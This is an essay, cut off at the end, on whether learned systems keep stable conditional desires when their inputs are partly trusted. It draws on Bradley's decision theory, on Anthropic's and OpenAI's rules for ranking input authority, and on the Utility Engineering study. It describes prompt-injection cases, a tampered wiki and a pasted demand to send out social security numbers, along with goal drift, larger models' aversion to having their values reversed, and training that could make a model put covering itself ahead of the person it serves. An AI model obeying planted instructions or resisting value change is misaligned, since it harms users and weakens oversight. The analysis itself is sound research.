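# Whether learned systems' preferences stay stable when their inputs are only partly trusted

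## What it means for a preference to be stable

Preference stability concerns whether an agent keeps wanting the same things as its beliefs change. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red wine if they are serving meat. The guest does not know the menu and phones to ask. The answer changes which wine the guest prefers to bring, but not which wine the guest prefers if the meal is fish or if it is meat, and in that sense the guest's tastes have not changed.

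The same question arises for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward. The best known are language models, which produce text in response to text. People now give them tasks that involve reading material written by strangers, so it matters a good deal whether that material only informs a model or also changes what the model pursues.

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it as better, which is the traditional reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A conditional preference is a ranking of two options on the supposition that some condition in fact holds. The guest has two conditional preferences before picking up the phone, and they are present attitudes, not forecasts of how the guest will feel when the fish arrives.

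The words "in fact" limit conditional preferences, in Bradley's sense, to the first of two kinds of supposing, which he distinguishes following the decision theorist James Joyce. Someone planning a budget may suppose that the rent money will run out this month, and should then keep the rest of her beliefs as they are, without also assuming that she will inherit money. In the second kind, someone supposes that it rained yesterday, knowing that it did not, and may have to give up other things she knows, such as that she went for a walk in the park.

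Belief and desire both come in degrees. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe a belief as the weight an agent gives to a proposition in its picture of the world, and a desire as the degree to which the agent prefers the proposition to be true. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Bradley represents desire with a number called desirability, which measures how good it would be to learn that something is true. A conditional desire is a number for how strongly an agent wants something, supposing that a condition holds.

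The guest could rely on rankings, without strengths, because the guest got a definite answer. Often, though, an experience or a report shifts credences without making anything certain. Bradley quotes Frank Ramsey's 1926 observation that a person who thinks she remembers something, but is not sure, still has some ground for believing it. Suppose the hosts' young son answers the phone and thinks that dinner is fish. Suppose also that the wrong bottle with meat would be eight times as bad as the wrong bottle with fish. Then red is the better choice until the guest's credence in fish passes eight ninths, or about 89%. If the boy's report raises it from 50% to 80%, the guest should still bring red. If a second report raises it to 95%, the guest should switch to white. The conditional desires stay the same throughout, but the guest needs their strengths, not just their rankings, to know when to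 switch.

A preference is stable in the relevant sense when conditional desires stay the same while credences change, so a stable preference can still lead to different choices. A guest who brought white wine whatever the hosts said would be easier to predict, but only because the menu no longer affected the choice.

### Three causes of a changed choice

Bradley divides the causes of preference change broadly into changes in belief and changes in taste. A drinker who learns that red wine, but not white, reduces the chance of a heart attack may come to prefer red because of a change in belief. The drinker wanted to avoid heart attacks all along. A preference can also change because of a belief about something the preferred option doesn't itself bring about. For example, a parent who plans to take the children to the park if work finishes early hears that no rain is forecast. Leaving early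 becomes more attractive, though the forecast has no effect on when work finishes.

Changes in taste are changes in conditional desire. Bradley's examples involve odd ways of learning things. One person learns what heavy drinking does by reading about it, another by drinking heavily. Both learn the same fact, but the drinker may also develop a disgust for wine that does not follow from it. Bradley calls such effects non-rational, because they do not depend on the content of what the person has learnt, and sets taste aside to concentrate on belief.

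Researchers studying learned systems cannot set this kind of change aside so easily, because training can produce it. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, gives an example. Anthropic worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this did the person no good, would generalise from the rule and come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Such a model would weigh the same two outcomes differently than before, in the same circumstances. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding of how training generalises and reports no experiment to support it.

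An apparent change of desire may always turn out to be a change of belief about something that the stated condition left out. Suppose the dinner guest discovers that the white wine has turned to vinegar. The guest's tastes are the same, but the guest now prefers red even with fish, which looks like a change in a conditional preference. The condition "the hosts serve fish" was too coarse, and "the hosts serve fish and both bottles are sound" would have captured the original preference better. It is therefore hard to tell from a few choices what a system "really" wants.

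The remaining cause is how the question is asked or answered. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes an example about shoplifting. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with it, but should help a shopkeeper who asks what methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the answer. OpenAI concedes that this is not ideal, and treats any abuse as misuse by the human.

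However, the shopkeeper example is not a clear case of an unstable preference, because the wording also gives evidence about who is asking, and a model that responds to it may be responding sensibly to uncertain evidence. In a clear case, the choice would change while the evidence stayed the same. For example, a model that tends to pick whichever of two options is listed first will change its choice when the options are swapped, and no belief about the options or desire for either of them explains the change.

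An observer who sees only the two choices cannot tell which cause was at work. The observer has to vary one thing at a time, either by rewording the question while keeping the facts the same, or by supplying a fact and checking whether the model's choices assuming that fact are the same as before. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, because the explanation is another output whose wording may depend on the question.

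### What a language model receives

The dinner guest has one source of evidence, hosts who know what they are cooking, while a language model has several sources at once. In OpenAI's scheme, the input is a conversation in which each message has a role that marks its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search. Documents can arrive inside a user's message or through a tool.

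OpenAI ranks these sources by authority. Certain fixed rules in the *Model Spec* rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions in that order, and then by defaults that context alone can override. Tool output, quoted text and attached files have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. Otherwise, any instructions they contain count as information.

Anthropic uses an analogy with employment to reach a similar arrangement. Claude should treat an operator (a business or individual building on Anthropic's models) like a relatively trusted employer, and a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Claude should not trust either unconditionally. Anthropic calls tool results, search results and shared documents "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them,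 but not simply follow them.

The main reason for the unequal treatment is that operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take responsibility for how their products use the model. Someone who writes a web page has not agreed to any such policies and may not know that a model is reading it. Untrusted input, in this sense, is text or data from a party with no authority to set the system's goals.

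Authority and reliability are easily confused but should be kept separate. A reference work can be right nearly all the time without having any authority to give a model orders, and a user who is entitled to set the task can be wrong about the facts. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool while doubting a low-quality website, but neither has the authority to give it commands. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. OpenAI's intended verdict is that the comment is spam. The note has no authority over that verdict, but it is rather good evidence of what the commenter was trying to do.

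Partly trusting a source means giving some probability, but not certainty, to its working as it is said to work. OpenAI describes a user who tells a model to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now includes directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative rights. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask for confirmation. The case fits the pattern of the wine example quite well, because the user still wants the IT department's procedures carried out, but this page is now less likely to contain them.

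It is harder to say whether a legitimate instruction changes a model's preferences. When a user asks for a shorter draft, we can describe the model equally well as acquiring a new goal or as having always wanted to give the user what she asks for and now learning what that is. The model behaves the same way under either description, so we cannot use its behaviour to choose between them.

All these sources also reach the model in the same form. Software first converts text, images and sound into tokens, which for text are small units such as a word or part of a word. The application labels each message with a role, but the wording of a sentence doesn't establish who wrote it. A manager's request and a stranger's email could both contain "Forward this to the accounts team."

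The labels also do not always identify the true author. Developers can send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, and users paste in text they have not read closely. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a summary of an article on productivity, but the pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The whole message is labeled as the user's. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask the user about the other request. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. OpenAI advises developers to enclose untrusted material in marked blocks or a structured data format, and warns that without such formatting it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell a planted instruction from the developer's own.

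None of this establishes how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the specification as partly a description and partly a target. It lists reasons why OpenAI's models fall short of the specification, including that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. The rules are also still changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the *Model Spec* on August 18, 2026, which among other things clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The changes OpenAI highlights do not include any to the order of authority.

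### Four views, and where they part

Bradley's theory of changing belief and desire is the best-developed basis for the view that conditional desires should stay fixed. If an experience only changes a guest's credences about the menu, it gives the guest no reason to want white wine with fish more or less than before.

Another view is that language models already have one stable set of preferences. Its defenders have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then estimate a single score for each outcome, called a fitted utility, that would account for the choices.

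Some researchers, however, hold that learned preferences depend on deployment context, meaning the task in which the model has to choose, such as writing a news article. The same model may rank the same outcomes differently in different tasks.

A final view is that an artificial system should learn what to value from an imperfect source, such as human instructions or corrections, rather than begin with any fixed values. It should also keep allowing for the chance that the source is mistaken.

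These four views address more than one question. Bradley's is a claim about how a rational agent ought to change its mind, and it could be right even if every existing model violated it. The claims about one stable set of preferences and about dependence on context are both empirical, and they compete. The proposal to learn values may conflict less than it seems to with the view that desires should stay fixed. A system might hold constant what it wants given each hypothesis about what people value, and learn only which hypothesis is true.

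That reconciliation works only if conditional desires can stay fixed when a source is in doubt. The guest's phone call was supposed to change only beliefs about dinner. A report from a doubtful source may also change what the listener thinks of the source, and therefore how the listener interprets everything else the source has reported.

The views also disagree about what a new context changes. When a model chooses one way when asked directly and another way in a news article, its desires may differ between the two settings. Or its desires may be the same, and the article may imply different facts or call for a different kind of answer. The choices alone are compatible with all three explanations.

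The third disagreement is over whether untrusted input changes a model's goals. A model that reads a hostile web page might come to believe something false and do harm while still pursuing the goal its user assigned. It might instead end up serving the goal of whoever wrote the page, or depart gradually from its assigned goal over a long task, which researchers call goal drift. The damage could be the same in all three cases, but better fact-checking would help mainly in the first, where the problem is a false belief.

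## The view that conditional desires stay fixed while beliefs move

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought his two most important ideas were a version of decision theory and a rule for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence, but he wrote little about how they fit together. Bradley combines them into a single account of how beliefs and desires should change. This account is the strongest case for the view that an agent can rationally change its choice while everything it wants on each supposition about the facts stays the same.

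### Revising beliefs without certainty

Classical Bayesian theory covers an agent who becomes certain of something, for example that dinner is fish. The agent's new credences should then equal its old credences conditional on fish. As Jeffrey often pointed out, this is correct exactly when the agent is now certain that dinner is fish and its credences conditional on fish have not changed. The second condition is called rigidity.

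Jeffrey's own rule keeps rigidity and gives up certainty. It starts from a partition, a set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, of which exactly one is true. Each possibility is a cell of the partition. An experience changes the agent's credences in the cells from p(Aᵢ) to q(Aᵢ), and the agent then works out its new credence in any other proposition B:

q(B) = Σᵢ p(B|Aᵢ) q(Aᵢ)

Here p(B|Aᵢ) is the old credence in B given Aᵢ. The agent averages these conditional credences, using the new credences in the cells as weights. Suppose the dinner guest thinks that dinner has a 20% chance of running late if it is fish and a 70% chance if it is meat. At even odds of fish and meat, the chance of a late dinner is 45%. If a report raises the credence in fish to 80%, the 20% and 70% stay the same, and the chance of a late dinner falls to 30%. This procedure, called Jeffrey conditioning, is correct only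 if the experience does not change the conditional credences given each cell, so that q(B|Aᵢ) = p(B|Aᵢ).

Some reports change conditional credences. Someone once told Bradley that a magpie may dive-bomb an intruder who disturbs it while it has young in the nest. He became much more confident that a magpie would attack given that it had young, but had no reason to change how likely he thought magpies were to have young. Dividing the possibilities into "young" and "no young" would miss everything he had learnt. He needed three cells: young and an attack, young and no attack, and no young. The partition has to be fine enough to capture what the agent learnt, and an agent can't use Jeffrey's formula to check whether it is.

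### Desirability and conditional desirability

In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent has both a credence p and a desirability v for each proposition. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

v(X or Y) = [v(X)p(X) + v(Y)p(Y)] / p(X or Y)

Under the desirability axiom, the desirability of a prospect is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If a fish dinner is worth 10 to a guest, a meat dinner is worth 4, and fish is three times as likely as meat, then the news that there will be a dinner is worth 8.5.

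Desirability therefore depends on what an agent expects as well as what it likes. It also follows that something the agent is already certain of has no value as news. Bradley usually gives the logical truth T (for example, "it will rain or it won't") a desirability of zero, so good news scores above zero and bad news below.

An agent's own actions are propositions too, such as "I bring white wine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that an agent therefore assesses its options much as an outsider would, which is arguably a weakness. But the agent can also describe a decision as it sees it, even if its action is connected with the facts that determine the outcome. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the framework for agents that regard themselves as part of the world, because they can hold beliefs about what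 they will do and need not rank things they consider impossible.

Bradley adds a measure of how strongly an agent wants X on the supposition that A is true:

v(X|A) = v(AX) − v(A) + v(T)

AX means that A and X are both true. With v(T) set at zero, the conditional desirability of X given A is the value of learning AX minus the value of learning A alone. Bradley's example is a picnic with friends. Sun makes a picnic better, so learning that there will be a sunny picnic is worth more than the sum of the values of learning of sun and of a picnic separately. It is worth as much as learning that it will be sunny plus then learning that there will be a picnic.

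An agent whose values do not add up in this way can be exploited. Suppose the agent will buy or sell any of these prospects at what it considers a fair price. It values sun at $5 and a picnic, given sun, at $8, but values the two together at $15 instead of $13. A trader can sell the agent the combination for $15, then buy back the sun for $5 and the picnic-given-sun for $8. The agent ends up with what it started with, minus $2. If it valued the combination at only $11, the trader would sell the parts and buy back the whole. Bradley's paper reverses these two sequences, apparently by mistake, but the argument still works. Bradley calls the argument rough because truths are hard to buy and sell, and because an extra dollar is not worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one.

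A rival measure equates the desirability of X given A with v(AX). Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, argues that the two measures differ only in where they put zero, and traces the point to Jeffrey (1977), *A note on the kinematics of preference*. If two independent goods are worth $5 each, $5 seems the right price for one of them if you already have the other, which favours Bradley's measure. But if desirability measures how happy you would be to learn something, the rival measure's value of $10 is just as natural.

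Bradley thinks the choice between the two measures matters. His example is a woman who decides to get fit and comes to welcome a long walk to work, while caring no more or less than before about phoning her mother on the way. Her conditional desire for the phone call changes on the rival measure but not on his. That is a good reason to prefer his measure for tracking a single desire over time. The choice of measure makes no difference when choosing between two options, because the gap between X and Y, supposing A, is v(AX) − v(AY) on either measure.

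### The rule for new desires

Bradley can now ask how desires should respond when credences shift across a partition. Let v and p be the agent's old desirabilities and credences, and w and q the new ones. The new attitudes have to obey the desirability axiom like the old ones, so

w(X) = Σᵢ w(XAᵢ) q(Aᵢ|X)

Bradley then assumes that conditional desires are rigid, meaning that w(X|Aᵢ) = v(X|Aᵢ) for every cell. Given his definition of conditional desirability, and with T worth the same before and after, this means that w(XAᵢ) = v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ). Substituting gives

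w(X) = Σᵢ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] q(Aᵢ|X)

Together with Jeffrey's rule for beliefs, this is what Bradley calls generalised conditioning.

The formula does not yet say how desirable the cells themselves have become. For that Bradley needs a further principle, that a change in the probabilities of the cells should not change how desirable they are relative to one another. He would much rather teach an advanced course in decision theory than an introductory course in logic. Getting wind of which course his head of department has in mind for him should not change how much he prefers the first to the second. The simplest way to satisfy the principle is to lower every cell by the same amount, k, so that w(Aᵢ) = v(Aᵢ) − k. Since T has to keep its old value, k can only be

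k = Σᵢ v(Aᵢ) q(Aᵢ) − v(T)

and the rule becomes

w(X) = Σᵢ v(XAᵢ) q(Aᵢ|X) − k

The number k measures how much better the world has turned out than the agent previously thought, or how much worse if k is negative. If Bradley hears that he will probably get the advanced course, k is positive. Getting it would then be less of a pleasant surprise, and getting the logic course would be a bigger disappointment. But k is the same for every prospect, so it cancels out when an agent compares two options.

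Bradley proves that if an agent's conditional desires are rigid, its conditional beliefs must be rigid too, so the assumption of rigid desires is stronger than it may look. This is because desirability measures how good it would be to learn that something is true. Suppose that, given A, things would be better by 10 with X than without it. Learning X is then worth 5 to an agent who thought X had an even chance, but only 1 to an agent who already considered it 90% likely. So an agent that changes how likely it thinks X is, given A, must also change some of its desires given A. For the guest whose white wine has turned to vinegar, a new belief about the bottle was enough to change a conditional desire.

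### A request to delete a file

Suppose that an agent looks after someone's files, and a message arrives saying that the owner wants one of them deleted. If she does, deleting the file is better than keeping it by 20. If she does not, keeping it is better by 40. Suppose also that whether the agent deletes the file is independent of what she wants, so that news of the deletion would be no evidence about her wishes. If q is the agent's credence that she wants the file deleted, then deleting beats keeping by

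20q − 40(1 − q) = 60q − 40

The choice flips at a credence of q = 2/3. At a credence of 0.5, deleting the file scores 10 lower than keeping it, so the agent should keep it. If the message is convincing enough to raise the credence to 0.9, deleting scores 14 higher, and the agent deletes the file even though none of its conditional desires have changed.

Bradley's example of this pattern is about hay fever. A friend sometimes serves lunch outdoors, and ignores the pollen count when deciding where to serve it. Bradley enjoys eating outside but suffers when the count is high, so he hopes to eat indoors. When the count turns out much lower than he expected, he hopes to eat outside. He still likes fresh air and dislikes sneezing as much as before.

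We can follow all the numbers in the file example if we suppose the agent starts at a credence of 0.5 and thinks it is equally likely to delete or keep the file. The values in the first four rows of the middle column are one set that fits the gaps of 20 and 40.

| Prospect | Desirability at credence 0.5 | Desirability at credence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, and she wants it deleted | 15 | 11 |
| Keep, and she wants it deleted | −5 | −9 |
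| Delete, and she wants it kept | −25 | −29 |
| Keep, and she wants it kept | 15 | 11 |
| Delete | −5 | 7 |
| Keep | 5 | −7 |

Each of the first four values falls by k = 4. With these values, the agent does slightly better on average if the owner wants the file deleted, so the message is mildly good news. The gaps of 20 and 40 are the same in both columns, and only the last two rows change places.

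The rule takes the credence of 0.9 as given. Working out how much a message from a doubtful sender should change the agent's credence is a separate problem that requires a model of trust.

The independence assumption also matters because if the agent took its own deletion of the file as a sign that the owner wanted it gone, deleting would look better for that reason alone. This is because Jeffrey's theory measures how good it would be to learn that the agent had deleted the file. Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists choose by a different measure, choiceworthiness, which depends on what would happen if the agent acted. Both measures lead to the same choice as long as deleting neither influences the owner's wishes nor gives evidence about them.

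An observer can test whether an agent's goals have changed by checking whether the credence at which it switches choices has moved. A switch alone does not reveal this. An agent that switches to deleting when its credence that the deletion is wanted passes 2/3 cares twice as much about avoiding a wrongful deletion as about carrying out a wanted one. If it later switches at 1/2, with the options and the facts in each cell unchanged, the relative strength of its conditional desires has changed. The hard part is estimating the agent's credence, and the test is only as good as that estimate. The test also recovers only the ratio of the two strengths, since strengths of 10 and 20 would give the same switching point as 20 and 40.

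Treating actions as news leads to an odd result once the agent has made up its mind. If it becomes certain that it will delete the file, the deletion is no longer news and its desirability drops to that of T, which seems to leave the agent no reason to go ahead. Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put a puzzle of this kind to Jeffrey. Bradley answers that the gap between the options stays the same. If the agent's credence that it will delete the file rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the desirability of deleting falls from 7 to 0.14, but that of keeping falls from −7 to −13.86, so deleting is still 14 ahead. At complete certainty there is no alternative left to compare. Jeffrey replied that the agent is indifferent at that point only because it is already acting, so the indifference gives it no reason to stop.

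### Undoing an update

Suppose the agent later discovers that the message was forged, and its credence goes back to 0.5. Applying the same rule in the other direction restores every figure in the table. Bradley proves that whenever generalised conditioning leads from one state of mind to another, it also leads back, provided that every cell keeps a probability above zero. The first update changed the cells' probabilities and how good each cell was compared with what the agent expected, but it changed nothing within the cells. Restoring the old probabilities therefore restores everything that the agent calculated from them.

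If the agent had become certain that the owner wanted the file deleted, the other cell, in which she wanted it kept, would have had a probability of zero. Calculating a credence conditional on that cell would require dividing by zero. Jeffrey's theory also excludes propositions with zero probability from the agent's preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The agent's new attitudes would no longer reflect that keeping the file was better by 40 if she wanted it kept, and this rule could not restore that information from any later evidence. This is a strong reason not to treat a partly trusted source as certain, even when it is very likely to be right.

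However, the rule does not specify which credence the agent should return to, so the agent needs a record of the old one or some new evidence. Returning to the old credence also does not undo what the agent has already done. If it deleted the file at a credence of 0.9, going back to 0.5 does not recover the file, so the 40 has to include the harm of an irreversible mistake.

### From fixed rankings to the rule

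So far the rule rests on the assumption that the strengths of conditional desires stay fixed. In Theorem 13, Bradley tries to derive the rule from conditional preferences, which are only rankings. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms before and after a change, and its conditional preferences given each cell of a partition stay the same, then generalised conditioning on that partition describes the change. This gives the general formula, but the version with k still needs the extra principle about the relative desirability of the cells.

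Most of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms are familiar from other theories of rational choice. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must be transitive and continuous. The distinctive axiom is averaging, which requires that when X and Y cannot both be true, "X or Y" never rank above both or below both. Another axiom, impartiality, in effect makes the agent's preferences consistent about which prospects it considers equally likely. It is less obvious than averaging, and Jeffrey defended it by saying that "the axiom is there because we need it."

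Theorem 13 also assumes that preferences are unbounded, so that no finite scale of desirability could represent them. Without this assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions could fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more likely, so the agent's choices would not determine its beliefs.

Within a single cell, an agent's rankings can determine the strengths of its desires, because the theory allows the agent to divide any prospect further, for example by how a coin would land. How the agent ranks a sure thing against various gambles shows how much more it wants one outcome than another.

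Fixed rankings do not seem to be enough across cells, though. Suppose the file agent comes to care twice as much about everything at stake if the owner wants the file deleted, and the same as before about everything at stake if she does not. The rankings within each cell, including those of gambles, stay the same. But the 20 has become 40, and the choice now flips at 1/2. The generalised conditioning formula cannot produce this change, because it keeps the gaps within each cell the same. Bradley's proof treats each cell separately and does not show that the same scale fits them all. This does not undermine the rule, which follows directly from fixed strengths, but the theorem needs the stronger condition that strengths stay fixed relative to one another across cells.

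Even with that repair, an agent could satisfy the general formula and still change which cell it hopes is true. For example, it might come to wish that the owner wanted the file deleted, with no change in its conditional desires. This wish makes no difference to its choice as long as nothing it does affects what she wants. If it could talk to her, the wish would give it a reason to persuade her to want the file deleted. Bradley's principle about the cells rules out such a change when new beliefs are the only cause.

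The formula also rules out very little until someone specifies the partition. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, reports Bradley's result that any two states of mind are related by generalised conditioning on some partition. An observer who chose the partition after seeing an agent's behaviour could therefore make almost any change look orderly. To claim that the agent's conditional desires stayed fixed, the observer has to specify the partition before seeing the behaviour.

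Grüne-Yanoff's main complaint is about changes that begin with a desire. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She could now rank Bangladeshi food first, last or in the middle, and Bradley's model does not determine which. Grüne-Yanoff thinks she should keep every old preference she has no good reason to give up, partly because revising preferences takes effort and long-range plans depend on stable preferences. The complaint doesn't apply to the file example, where only beliefs changed, but it shows that the theory offers little guidance when a desire changes for a reason other than a change in belief.

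Bradley (2015) later limited the scope of the whole approach. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* describes Bayesian decision theory as essentially correct for agents who know all their options and all the relevant possibilities, and who can judge precisely how likely and how desirable each one is. He thinks people rarely meet these conditions. An agent that had never considered that a message might be forged would have no cell for that possibility, and applying the rule would not create one.

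### Why the credence of a condition should not matter

Bradley begins with an argument for keeping conditional preferences fixed that he finds tempting but insufficient. Suppose an experience changes only how likely and how desirable the cells are. If the agent's preference between X and Y given cell A also changed, the experience must have done something else as well, which contradicts the supposition. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. It does not rule out that the change within the cell was a rational response to the change in the credences.

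His better argument is based on what it means to suppose something. Whether A is true may greatly affect how good X and Y are, but an agent that compares them on the supposition that A is true has already taken that into account, so how likely A is should make no further difference. The file agent knows that deleting the file is better by 20 if the owner wants it deleted. It reached that figure by assuming that she does, so the figure doesn't depend on whether the agent believes this to degree 0.5 or 0.9. The argument seems just as good for strengths as for rankings, so it also supports the stronger condition that Theorem 13 needs.

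Bradley admits that this argument is not conclusive either. He thinks it shows that conditional preferences cannot change merely because A affects how desirable other things are. But they could still change if the agent's conditional beliefs changed. If the message changed what the agent thought deletion would do, supposing the owner wanted it, the figure of 20 could change too. Bradley therefore needs a separate argument for the rigidity of conditional beliefs.

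Bradley lists several arguments that others have given for rigidity. Some appeal to symmetry, and some to the idea that an agent should change its credences as little as the new evidence allows. The most common is the dynamic Dutch book argument, according to which an agent committed to any other policy for revising its beliefs would accept a series of bets that it considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. How much these arguments establish is controversial, and there are apparent counterexamples to rigidity. Bradley concludes that, if the counterexamples are real, Theorem 13 serves more to identify the cases where generalised conditioning applies than to justify it.

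## The view that language models have one stable set of preferences

Bradley's theory describes how an agent with settled desires should respond to evidence. It leaves open whether any language model has such desires. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models do. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of value fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, even though developers did not write them in.

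### From questionnaires to forced choice

Earlier researchers looked for values in language models with tests designed for people, such as political compass tests, opinion surveys and personality inventories. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Individual studies found consistent patterns, but the results shifted with the prompt language, question order, answer options and reply format. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Rozen and colleagues that models showed a human-like structure of values only when the prompt assigned them a persona.

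Rating scales cause some of the trouble, because a model has to apply the same standard to every question to use "agree" and "strongly agree" consistently. Choosing between two options requires no such standard, and the experimenter can swap the options and ask again to check whether the model tends to pick whichever comes first. Trhlik and colleagues give these as the reasons later researchers turned to forced pairwise choice, in which the model must name one of two options and say nothing else.

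### How choices become utilities

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model ("You receive a kayak") and others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers presented the model with two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, because the model's answers vary. They also swapped the order of the options and pooled the results to calculate, for each pair, the probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other.

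Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of compute. The researchers therefore start with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit provisional utilities to the answers. They then focus on pairs whose outcomes seem close in utility and have been in few comparisons, refit the utilities, and repeat. As a result, they ask few questions about pairs like the kayak and the asteroid, where the answer is obvious.

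The fitting uses a model of judgement that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with its own mean and variance. A comparison of A with B amounts to drawing one value from each curve and picking the higher. The chance of choosing A is then

P(A over B) = Φ[(mean A − mean B) / √(variance A + variance B)]

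where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are one apart and both variances are 1, the expression in square brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the chance of choosing A is about 0.76. If both variances were 4, the same gap would give only 0.64.

The researchers can test the assumption of a single scale. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The language model should choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 92% of the time. A model with no common scale could show the first two preferences and still usually choose C over A. Mazeika and colleagues held out some comparisons, fitted the utilities to the rest, and counted the held-out comparisons in which the language model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean.

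These predictions depend only on the differences between means. Adding 5 to every mean would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a fitted utility of zero has no special meaning.

### Coherence in larger models

The main experiments covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, though an appendix lists more than thirty. The most capable, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Many of the graphs order models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, so "larger" here partly means "more capable".

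More capable models chose more decisively, favouring the same outcome across repetitions and regardless of which option was presented first. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete, covering more of the possible comparisons. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices in unseen comparisons with steadily greater accuracy as scale increased.

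They found related evidence inside the models using linear probes, which are simple formulas, fitted by regression, that extract information from a network's internal activity. Probes given only the activity produced by a single outcome could predict that outcome's utility, and in larger models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. The information is therefore present before the model compares outcomes, but a probe cannot establish that the model uses it to choose.

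A consistent ranking is much less than the kind of preference Bradley describes, which has to combine with beliefs. In the nearest test, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two were closer together in larger models. The same trend held when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. Jeffrey's desirability axiom requires the same averaging for news that one of several things has happened. However, the experiment did not give a model new, uncertain evidence and then check whether its utilities changed by the right amount.

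Larger models also valued some outcomes as means to others. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting situations, which led to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. As models got larger, the utilities they gave the starting situations more closely matched the utilities they gave the likely results. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

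Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities predict more than one-letter answers by asking open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the ranking leaves a large minority of answers unexplained.

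The utilities of models from different developers also became more similar as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains this. If so, a coherent ranking may partly reflect what people generally write about the things being ranked, such as kayaks and asteroids. The researchers reply that a utility function has far more structure than an ordinary bias and can guide choices, regardless of its origin.

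Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed, and measured how desirable the model found them. Larger models were more averse to reversing their stronger preferences, though the researchers add that this does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Retraining can change a model's preferences. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of simulated American citizens, its agreement with the majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Any stable set of preferences therefore belongs to a particular trained version of a model.

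The paper's results on money and delay are harder to reconcile with stable preferences. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and various sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply over the first months and then more slowly. Such curves can cause preferences to reverse as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum by 1 plus half the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,400 in a month, which is worth only $933 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth $143 and $187, and the agent prefers the $1,400. After a year it would switch to the $1,000, having learnt nothing except that time had passed. The experiment did not test for this reversal directly, because one of the two payments was always an immediate $1,000.

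### Exchange rates between outcomes

The most widely quoted results concern how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for different quantities of each good, such as 10 or 100 lives in a given country, and fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

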